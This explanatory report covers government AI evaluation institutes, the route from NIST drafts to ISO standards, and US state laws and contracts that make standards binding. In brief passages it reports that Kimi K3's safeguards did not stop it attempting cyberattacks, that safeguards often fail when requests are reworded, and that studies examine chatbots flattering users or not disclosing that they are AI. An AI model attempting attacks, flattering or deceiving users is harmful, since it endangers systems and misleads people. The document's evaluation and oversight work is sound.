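UK AISI has had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, but it depends on their continued consent, some of which lapsed in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model.

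On 12 October the British government announced that it would keep its early access after all. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he was "very confident" about testing the latest models but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law requiring access as a condition of selling a model in the UK would give the institute more leverage, but an American company could still face conflicting demands from Washington and might respond by releasing its models later in Britain.

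The governing Labour Party promised such a law before the 2024 election. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* quotes the manifesto's commitment to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a UK Parliament committee has since asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments are still sufficient.

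Andy Burnham, the prime minister, set out the current position on 30 November 2026. Burnham called for international agreement on four points:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

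In the accompanying announcement, the government promises to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten rules for essential services and data centres, but doesn't mention a bill on AI models. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation at home. UK AISI therefore still has no legal power over developers and no date by which it might get any.

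The institute's remit is expanding into standards, though. The government wants it to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and has offered its expertise to other countries. Until recently the institute mainly tested models and published methods, while drafting standards was closer to NIST's job. Burnham also suggested that independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Experts inside a company could watch how it trains and uses a model over months, which a short test before release can't show. But they would depend on the company for information and might become less willing to criticise it.

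### Japan and South Korea: guides and a statute

Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. In September 2024 the institute published guides to evaluating AI safety and to red teaming. The evaluation guide is broader than the British remit. It lists ten aspects of a system for evaluators to consider, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. An organisation testing a recruitment chatbot could use the guide to plan a check for bias. UK AISI has told the public not to expect such checks from it.

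The Japanese guides are voluntary, and the institute has no power to impose them. The institute now also tests models itself, as it did with GLM-5.3, so it resembles a smaller version of NIST and the US centre combined.

South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act allows the science ministry to run such an institute and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, developing evaluation criteria and methods, and cooperating with other countries.

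Because the Act lists the institute's tasks, the Korean remit is harder to change than the British or American one. A minister could cut the institute's budget or choose which tasks to emphasise, but could not remove a task from the Act by press release. The drawback is that if a new kind of risk appears that the list doesn't cover, the government may have to interpret the list generously or ask the legislature to amend it. The institute provides technical advice, while the ministry enforces the Act.

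### Singapore, Canada and Australia

In May 2024 Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, which Nanyang Technological University had been running since 2022. A separate public initiative, the AI Verify Foundation, runs assurance trials with companies. Its 2025 pilot paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations learned about their own applications, and the testers learned what customers need from an assessment.

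These trials concern systems, whereas UK AISI and the US centre mainly test models. The insurer's chatbot, for example, consists of a language model, a search tool, a store of policy documents, a filter and a set of instructions. A good model can still give a customer the wrong answer if the search tool retrieves last year's policy. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises an article by the Singapore institute on how to test for such failures. The article recommends that evaluators identify the risks, build a realistic environment and representative data, and measure how the system reached a result as well as the result itself. It also recommends combining fixed rules, language-model graders and people, since each is likely to miss some errors.

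The drawback is that results for a system don't transfer easily. If the insurer changes its filter, it may need a new test, and another insurer using the same model can't rely on the first one's results. A government with a small institute can't assess every application in the country, so it makes sense for Singapore to help develop a market of private testers.

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, somewhat less than the US centre's maximum of US$10 million and a small fraction of the British budget. Much of the programme funds outside researchers. The institute has also advised evaluators to disclose as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but to withhold details such as dangerous test questions and successful jailbreaks. An evaluator with a private benchmark could follow this advice by publishing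 how it built and scored the test, but not the tasks.

Australia joined the international network in 2024 but announced its own institute only in November 2025, with work to begin in early 2026. In May 2026 it agreed with UK AISI to collaborate on best practices and share research findings. Borrowing methods and software takes a new institute fewer resources than developing them, but a mistake in one country's method may then spread to the others.

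### China's committee and association

China divides similar tasks differently. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes detailed requirements for AI services but doesn't test each new model. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, connects universities, state-backed research institutes and other organisations, and represents Chinese work on AI safety abroad.

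A TC260 document from February 2024 sets detailed requirements for generative AI services. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values", and others cover discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the service on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs two smaller sets of questions, one asking for prohibited content and the other harmless. The service must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in the first set and no more than 5 percent of those in the second.

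The last rule is sensible because a service could otherwise pass the refusal test by refusing nearly everything. The 90 percent threshold has the same sampling problem as the triage example. A service with a true rate of exactly 90 percent acceptable answers would fail a 1,000-question test almost half the time, while one with a true rate of 92 percent would fail about once in a hundred tests. A cautious provider would therefore aim somewhat above the threshold.

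NIST's documents mostly leave pass marks to the organisation doing the evaluation. TC260 sets the pass mark as well as the method, whereas the American division of labour treats setting the pass mark as outside TEVV. It has also published a broader framework on AI risks, and the 2025 version gives more attention to loss of control and the misuse of open models.

The association is harder to compare with UK AISI, although its organisers presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It mainly coordinates and communicates, though some of its member organisations have technical staff and test models. A foreign government seeking a joint model test would probably need to work with a member laboratory. To understand Chinese test requirements, it would do better to read TC260's documents.

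### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India, which both do similar work, were not members. In its mission statement, the network described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

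In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government says the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

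In February 2026, the members published a list of practices for automated evaluations, based on the San Diego discussions, along with questions they had not settled. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary and notes that it reflects much of the US centre's work, including the draft of AI 800-2. The longer guide for independent evaluators followed in July. American methods have gained international support before NIST has finished AI 800-2. Shared methods make results easier to compare across borders, but the ten members' agreement is weaker evidence for a method than if each had developed it independently.

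The July guide came with three articles on open questions, including the ones from Singapore and Canada. In the third, France's institute advises evaluators with little time or money to start from the decision the evaluation will inform and ask which results would change it. It recommends trying a light test first and going deeper if that test finds something. For example, if the hospital would reject the triage model for missing one critically ill patient in ten, a quick test on 50 critically ill patients might be enough to rule out a very poor model, though not to approve a good one.

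Members also test models together. In July 2025 UK AISI reported on an international exercise that tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. British and American evaluators later ran a narrower joint test of Kimi K3. They published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and shortly before Moonshot AI was due to release its weights.

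UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, as well as on the simulated company network. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The two bodies found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

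Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the company network, while the best closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten. With so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for Kimi K3's true success rate runs from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The result also depends on the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. UK AISI has found in other work that raising such limits changes agents' measured ability, so an attacker who used more tokens might succeed more often. The evaluators called the assessment preliminary, and Moonshot's hosting set-up had restricted which tests they could run. An approximate result within a week was probably more useful than a precise one two months later to a government deciding whether to warn companies about a model whose weights would soon be public.

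### Did the work change along with the names?

In Britain, the vocabulary changed more than the work. UK AISI added research on fraud and child sexual abuse, and kept much that doesn't fit a narrow idea of security. Since the name change, its blog has listed at least four studies under the heading "Human Influence", compared with one before. These studies cover how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters, why they flatter users, and whether they disclose that they are AI. The institute has also measured how much AI raises productivity at work. Titles don't show how many staff work on each subject, and the institute now publishes more on most topics, but its work clearly extends beyond weapons and hacking.

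The institute has also kept working on loss of control, although "safety" is no longer in its name. In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026, it warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing that this was highly uncertain.

The network's new name fits its recent output better. The UK blog lists one network-wide testing exercise, which took place before the renaming, and since then it lists mainly shared methods. Other members may have published tests that the blog doesn't list, and pairs of members have continued to test jointly.

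Governments also agree more easily on how to measure than on why. NIST says the US centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", whereas the British government emphasises public trust and wider adoption. Both can support the same advice on checking an automated grader, which may help to explain why the network continued after the American government turned away from the language of AI safety.

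## How does a government draft become a standard, and what changes on the way?

A government agency can draft a standard, but only a standards organisation can turn the draft into a voluntary consensus standard. In March 2025 NIST announced a pilot project, AI Standards Zero Drafts, to prepare texts for that process. It chose two subjects: TEVV, and the documentation of AI datasets and models. This is how far each had got by late November 2026, according to NIST's project page:

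| Step | TEVV | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| First full draft | Not yet | July 2026 |
| Final zero draft | Not yet | Not yet |
| Submission to the US committee | Not yet | Not yet |

### NIST's part of the route

NIST started the project because the people it consulted kept asking for AI standards quickly and for a wider range of people to help write them, including people whom AI systems affect. These needs are hard to meet together, so NIST collects comments before the formal process begins, by email and in listening sessions that outside groups host. It then plans to hand over an already detailed text.

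NIST first proposed four topics and asked which ones mattered most. It set aside two of them: maps of AI concepts and system designs, and technical measures, such as watermarks, against the risks of synthetic content. It may return to them if it extends the pilot.

Both of the chosen topics have since become narrower. ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation* (2025) gives the original TEVV topic as "methods and metrics", but by July 2025 NIST was proposing a general framework that would leave specific methods largely to an appendix. The documentation topic originally included the characteristics of AI systems, but NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) kept only datasets and models. The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers only documentation that an organisation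 intends to make public.

Amironesei and Dunietz left whole systems out of the draft because they found too little literature on how to document them. They also saw no principled way to include some components, such as the classifiers that screen a model's output, while excluding others. A vendor could therefore follow the draft by documenting the language model in the insurer's chatbot and publish nothing about the filter or the search tool.

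The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected to this gap. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of AI's most significant risks come from how components interact, and said it had found several research frameworks for documenting systems. Those frameworks show that the work is possible, but their number suggests that experts haven't settled on one approach. The July 2026 draft leaves the subject to future work.

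Business groups have been more supportive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) said NIST's role in bringing government and industry together was essential, and that public-facing documentation could benefit from more standardisation. NIST's next draft addressed the standardisation of that documentation, although the Chamber's comment may not have been the reason.

### From the US committee to an international vote

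NIST plans to submit both drafts to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI must then decide to propose a new project, and SC 42 must accept it.

The rules of ISO and IEC set out what happens next:

1. *Proposal.* The countries that participate in SC 42 vote on whether to start. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least five must commit experts to the work.
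2. *Preparation.* A working group writes a draft. A good zero draft could supply most of the text.
3. *Committee.* Countries comment, and the working group revises the draft until there is consensus.
4. *Enquiry.* National standards bodies vote on the draft over 12 weeks.
5. *Approval.* They vote on the final text over eight weeks. The committee can skip this vote if the enquiry led to no technical changes.
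6. *Publication.* ISO and IEC publish the standard.

A draft passes the enquiry vote if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Suppose 30 participating countries vote, and nobody else does. If 21 vote in favour and 9 against, the draft has 70 percent support but still fails, because 30 percent of the votes are negative.

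Each country has one vote, so NIST would have to persuade the other members of INCITS/AI before the United States could try to persuade other countries. Those countries could change even the basic definitions. For example, their experts might want to loosen NIST's strict definition of testing to cover improvised attacks on chatbots.

In its July 2025 outline, NIST said that after the handover it would have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national body. A year later, Amironesei and Dunietz wrote that NIST expects to "contribute heavily" but will be one of many contributors. These statements are compatible because a contributor with no extra votes can still do much of the work. NIST is already active in many SC 42 projects and, according to its March 2026 presentation, edits one on a data format for reporting AI incidents. Whoever writes the first draft also has an advantage,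 because everyone else starts by reacting to it.

The documentation draft already uses ISO's vocabulary to make the handover easier. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. The requirements apply only to organisations that claim their documentation conforms, and that claim isn't valid if a required item is missing.

### A framework instead of a set of tests

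NIST proposes a TEVV standard that would help organisations design their own evaluations. It would define the main terms and explain how they relate and what limits they have. It would then show how to turn an objective into requirements and choose methods to check them. One appendix would give worked examples, and another would summarise current methods.

NIST leaves out prescribed tests mainly because the field is changing too quickly. AI systems and the reasons for evaluating them also vary a great deal. A company deciding whether its product is ready for the market needs different evidence than an assessor does when checking conformity with a standard. Another reason is that NIST wants the framework to fit around SC 42's existing, narrower projects, which include a series on testing AI and a document on metrics for language tasks.

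This caution is hard to reconcile with NIST's own ranking of TEVV methods and metrics among the topics ready for standardisation. Perhaps only some methods are ready. Methods for measuring how often a classifier is right are much more settled than methods for measuring whether an agent can take over a company network.

A framework would give the hospital with the triage model and its vendor common terms for their contract. The standard would still apply if the vendor switched to a completely different kind of model, and the hospital could also use it to evaluate other software.

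But if the contract required only that the vendor follow the TEVV standard, the vendor might comply by testing on 50 patients or on 5,000. The hospital would still need to specify the data, the number of cases and the acceptable error rate itself. A small clinic without a statistician would probably get more help from a prescribed test, even an imperfect one.

### NIST's own publications, and the unfinished AI 800-1

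NIST has much more control over its own guidelines. It publishes an initial public draft, invites comments, then decides without a vote whether to revise the text, make it final or stop. On 9 November 2026, for example, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with a focus on agents, and gave the public until 18 December to comment. This route also allowed NIST to publish a full draft of the TEVV-Athlon in August 2026, while its proposed TEVV standard was still an outline.

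The disadvantage is that NIST can leave a draft unfinished. This seems to have happened to AI 800-1, voluntary guidelines for preventing people from deliberately misusing powerful models, for example to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or generate sexual images of children.

The US AI Safety Institute released the first draft in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes:

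- a new appendix on ways to measure misuse risk;
- two long appendices that apply the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks;
- more advice for organisations other than the developer, such as cloud providers and app stores;
- changes to make the guidelines proportionate and useful for developers of open models;
- more emphasis on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists.

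Assessing marginal risk is sensible. If a chatbot repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, refusing to release it won't do much to stop an attacker. However, the result depends on the baseline. If evaluators compare each new open-weight model with those already available, every release may add only a little risk while the total keeps growing.

The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sets seven objectives for developers. They should identify possible misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose what they did. The institute added "if necessary" to the objective on unauthorised access, which makes sense for developers who intend to publish their model's weights.

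The institute admitted that no one knew much about how to do this well. It warned that a cheap benchmark may suggest a dangerous ability that a more realistic test doesn't confirm, and that safeguards often fail when someone rewords a request. It left out accidental harm and the misuse of small, specialised models.

The comments influenced the text. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed changes that matched its earlier feedback but proposed five more, including one on risk thresholds.

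Five days after the second draft came out, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. The institute had cited the order as part of its authority for the guidelines and used its definition of the relevant models. It had also cited the National AI Initiative Act, which remained in force, so NIST could still finish the work. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and in June the institute became CAISI.

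The centre's list of publications includes no final version, and there is no sign of a formal withdrawal. In late 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the status as "processing consultation". The draft is the first document in its series, and NIST has since finished two later ones, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4.

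The change of remit is plausibly part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because CAISI kept cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons among its priorities, and the draft's longest additions cover these subjects. Advice on how companies should manage and disclose their risks fits less well with the commerce secretary's promise to free innovators from standards. The centre's later guidance has concentrated more on measurement. Its November 2026 draft on uplift studies, for example, covers part of the objective on measuring risk, though NIST has not presented it as a replacement for AI 800-1.

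Developers can still download and use AI 800-1, but they can't tell whether NIST still recommends it. ISO handles this better by giving each project a public stage code, including codes for projects that a committee has abandoned.

### Do standards arrive too late?

ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. Once a committee approves a project, it can choose a timetable of 18, 24 or 36 months. AI models change much faster. The US centre compared DeepSeek's models with GPT-5 in September 2025 and with GPT-5.5 eight months later. At that rate, the model used for comparison would change four times during a three-year project.

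Critics can therefore argue that an AI standard will be out of date when it appears. NIST partly agrees, and described AI standards as "trailing the technology" in a March 2026 presentation. Suppose SC 42 had started work in 2025 on a standard that required developers to test models' scientific knowledge with GPQA-Diamond. By May 2026 the leading models were already scoring close to the maximum, and the committee would probably still have been discussing the draft.

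The usual reply is that terms and processes last longer than particular tests. NIST's definitions of verification and validation come from ISO 9000, a general quality management standard, and they work reasonably well for language models. An instruction to write down an evaluation's purpose before choosing a method won't become obsolete when someone releases a better model.

SC 42's own record only partly supports this reply. It published its standard on AI concepts and terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022 and is already working on an amendment for generative AI, so terms can become incomplete too. But an amendment adds to a vocabulary that people can still use, whereas a benchmark that every model passes is of little use.

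It is also unclear whether zero drafts save time. Suppose NIST submits its TEVV draft in July 2027, the proposal vote takes three months, and SC 42 uses its fastest timetable of 18 months. The standard would appear in April 2029, about four years after NIST announced the project. A committee that started without a draft in March 2025 and took the usual three years would have finished in March 2028.

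This comparison is a little unfair to NIST. SC 42 might not have agreed to start in 2025, and collecting more opinions was one of the project's aims. Consulting more people early could also prevent objections later. But to show that it has sped up the process, NIST would also have to count the time before it hands over a draft.

### How could anyone tell whether a standard works?

Publishing a standard quickly is only useful if the standard improves something. NIST commissioned the economist Julia Lane to suggest how to find out. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, starts with a theory of change, which is an explanation of how an activity should lead to its intended result. It has five parts:

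| Part | Example for a TEVV standard |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Experts' time and existing research |
| Activities | Meetings, drafting and votes |
| Outputs | The published standard |
| Outcomes | Organisations adopt it and evaluate systems better |
| Goals | Faster innovation, lower costs and more trustworthy AI |

A standards organisation controls only the first three parts. Lane points out that people often treat developing a standard as an end in itself, so they stop at the outputs.

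To measure a standard's effect, an evaluator also needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Lane illustrates the approach with data integration, in which organisations combine records from several sources and match those that refer to the same person. A hospital, a laboratory and an insurer may each identify a patient differently, by name, date of birth or a code. AI can help with the matching, but a mistake could put one patient's test results in another's file. A TEVV standard could help staff choose and report suitable measures of these errors.

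Lane's case is a plan for an evaluation and contains no results, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose hospitals that adopt the standard reduce their wrong matches from 60 to 30 per 1,000 records in a year. Hospitals that don't adopt it also improve, from 60 to 40, because the software gets better. The adopters' errors fell by 30 and the others' by 20, so the estimated effect of the standard is 10 fewer errors per 1,000 records. Economists call this method difference in differences.

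Even this estimate could be wrong. Hospitals that choose to adopt a standard may have better technical staff and might have improved faster anyway. They may also adopt several standards at once, which makes it hard to separate the effects. A count of wrong matches may miss what matters most, such as whether errors are more common for some groups of patients. A result from hospitals also may not apply to banks.

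Lane found very little earlier research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and even less for new technologies. Nobody had applied this approach to standards before. Standards organisations can count downloads and purchases, but a download doesn't show that anyone followed the document. Lane suggests adding surveys and checking whether companies' published material is consistent with the standard.

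Such an evaluation could also help settle the argument about speed. If few organisations adopt a standard, researchers could ask whether it came too late, was too complicated, or was unknown to the people who needed it. Only the first of these problems calls for faster committees.

Full evaluations can be expensive, although using existing data reduces the cost. Lane mentions a federal task force that recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation of the organisation running a proposed research computing programme. That is about 1 percent of the organisation's proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years.

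Lane recommends collecting data before a standard takes effect, because a baseline is difficult to reconstruct afterwards. The delay to the TEVV standard gives NIST time to survey hospitals, insurers and other organisations about how they evaluate AI systems and how often they discover serious errors after deployment. NIST could then repeat the survey a few years after the standard comes out.

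## When does a voluntary standard become a legal duty in the United States?

A company does not have to follow a NIST guideline or an ISO standard unless a law, a contract or the company's own promises give the document legal force. The effect depends on how the law, contract or promise is worded. Some state laws protect companies that follow a recognised framework, while others require companies to publish their own framework and follow it. A court can also consider a standard when deciding whether a company was careless, even if the company did not have to follow it.

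State laws contain the most explicit references to AI standards, but several of them changed in 2026.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Role of standards |
|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Following a framework can support a defence |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must describe their approach to incorporating standards |
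| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California, but "in detail" |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Repealed before it took effect | Would have tied compulsory risk programmes to standards |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | No compulsory risk programme |

### Texas: a narrow safe harbour

The Texas law bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. It also contains a safe harbour that mentions NIST, but following NIST's guidance isn't enough to qualify. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through one of these:

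- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including red teaming;
- following guidelines set by state agencies;
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework for AI.

Only the internal review depends on a framework; a firm whose red team found the problem wouldn't need one. Suppose a recruitment firm's annual review finds that a manager set up the screening model to reject older applicants. To use the NIST defence, the firm would probably have to prove that the review uncovered the problem and that the firm was substantially complying with the profile. Substantial compliance is hard to prove because the profile lists about 200 suggested actions, none of them required, and the Texas law doesn't specify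 how many are enough. The firm's best evidence would be a record of which actions it took and why it thought the others didn't apply.

Because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, NIST can change the terms of the defence without a vote in Texas. If NIST revises the profile, as it may after the White House's request to revise the AI RMF, companies will have to compare their programmes with the new text immediately. A 2018 Ohio law on data breaches is more lenient. It gives businesses a defence against certain lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and allows them a year to adapt when NIST publishes a revision. The Ohio defence also depends on conformity regardless of how the business learned of the breach.

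Few companies in Texas are likely to need the NIST defence, because the law protects them in other ways. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and only after giving the company 60 days' notice. If the company fixes the violation in that time and documents the fix, the attorney general can't sue. The law also presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whether or not they followed a framework. The defence therefore matters mainly for violations that a company can't or won't fix. Penalties are $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a court finds incurable, and $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable one.

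Test results can matter even if a company never relies on the defence. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand any metrics the company uses to evaluate its system's performance, the system's known limitations and a description of its monitoring.

### Colorado: a duty that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 act would have given standards a larger role. Companies that used AI in important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, would have needed a risk management programme. Officials would have considered the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, among other things, when judging whether the programme was reasonable. A company that found and fixed a violation while complying with either document would also have had a defence.

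On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, before the old act was due to take effect on 30 June. The replacement drops the duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination that the old act would have placed on developers and deployers (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists "impact assessments and risk-management programs" as the old act's governance requirements and "None" as the new one's.

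Colorado's new AI law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

A company that paid for a 42001 certificate mainly to satisfy Colorado has lost much of the legal benefit it expected. Its customers may still value the certificate, and the records behind it could be useful in Texas. But the repeal makes it risky to build a whole testing programme around one state's reference to a standard.

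### California and New York: companies' own frameworks

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (the threshold in Biden's executive order) and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

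New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same list of standards as California's SB 53, but it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, which leaves less room for a vague answer (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Neither law names NIST, ISO or any particular document. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) confirmed in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer could apparently comply with this part of the California law by explaining that it had considered and rejected NIST's guidelines.

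A standard becomes binding once the developer commits to it in its framework. If a developer writes that it will follow NIST's AI 800-2 whenever it benchmarks a model for dangerous abilities, it has a legal duty to do so, even though NIST calls the document voluntary and hasn't finished it. The developer can remove the commitment, but must publish the new framework and justify the change within 30 days. Because these laws punish broken commitments, they also give companies a reason to make vaguer ones. A company might write, for example, that its tests are "informed by" AI 800-2, which is much harder to break.

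The penalties are modest for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review, which is less than 0.2 percent of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and its statute expressly counts a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation.

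A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is an early example of how such a case might arise. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. The group argued that if the framework's rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said SB 53 basically requires a developer to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state laws. The dispute was about what OpenAI's own document meant, and a more precise external standard might have made it easier to resolve.

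Most large developers already had such frameworks. The legislature cited this practice in its findings, but said that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed and that more modest bills, which resembled industry practice, had become law.

### Federal guidance in state law

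Both states can also make federal guidance binding more directly, but only for incident reporting. A state office can designate a federal "guidance document" if the document is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules. After that declaration, failing to meet the document's standards violates state law.

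California normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both require a warning within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If a future NIST guideline called for reports within ten days, California might accept it, but New York probably couldn't. Even in California, following the guideline would replace only the reporting duties. The developer would still have to publish and comply with its framework.

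### Federal contracts

A contract can legally require the company that signs it to follow almost any document. The Defense Department has done this for years with NIST's SP 800-171, which contains security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. The government can sue a contractor that knowingly lies about its compliance.

In 2021 the contractor MORSECORP gave the department a compliance score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in 2022 that the correct score was −142, but it didn't update the score until 2023, after it had received a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. The case was relatively simple because anyone could compare the two scores, but NIST's AI guidance has no equivalent score.

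The White House budget office (OMB) gives agencies their main instructions for AI purchases. Its Memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must, among other things, test these systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them afterwards. Under a companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, agencies are to write contract terms that let them meet these obligations.

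These memoranda bind agencies, so a vendor's duties depend on its contract. If a veterans' hospital bought the triage model, the contract could require the vendor to hand over test results, report any drop in accuracy and let the hospital run its own tests. If the hospital left these terms out, it would still have to test and monitor the model, but might not be able to get the information it needed from the vendor.

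A third memorandum, M-26-04 from December 2025, carries out an executive order against what the White House calls "woke AI". Agencies that buy language models must add contract terms on two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A vendor that breaks these terms could lose the contract and have to pay the cost of replacing its system. Checking neutrality is much harder than checking whether a contractor encrypts its files, because an evaluator would first have to decide what counts as a neutral answer.

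### Bank supervision

The Treasury's 2026 framework for financial services builds on the AI RMF with 230 control objectives that are far more specific. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that each institution first completes a questionnaire about how much it uses AI. The answers determine which controls it should consider, so a small credit union that uses one chatbot doesn't start with all 230.

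According to KPMG, the objectives add detail to NIST's functions, categories and subcategories, and the framework also takes account of ISO/IEC 42001 and older guidance on financial models. More than 100 financial institutions and two industry bodies, one of them the Cyber Risk Institute, helped develop the framework. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says many of the controls call for specific system behaviour, a named person in charge, and evidence that would pass an audit.

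One of the AI RMF's outcomes is that an organisation can switch off a system that isn't working as intended. A bank might turn this into a control by naming the manager who can shut down its loan model, running a practice shutdown every six months, and keeping the records. An examiner can check those records much more easily than a general statement that the bank can shut the model down.

The framework is not mandatory, as Mondaq notes, but it has influence because examiners regularly inspect banks. Lowenstein Sandler expects state regulators to treat guidance like this as a sign of good practice. That is plausible, although law firms that advise on compliance have some interest in making it sound urgent.

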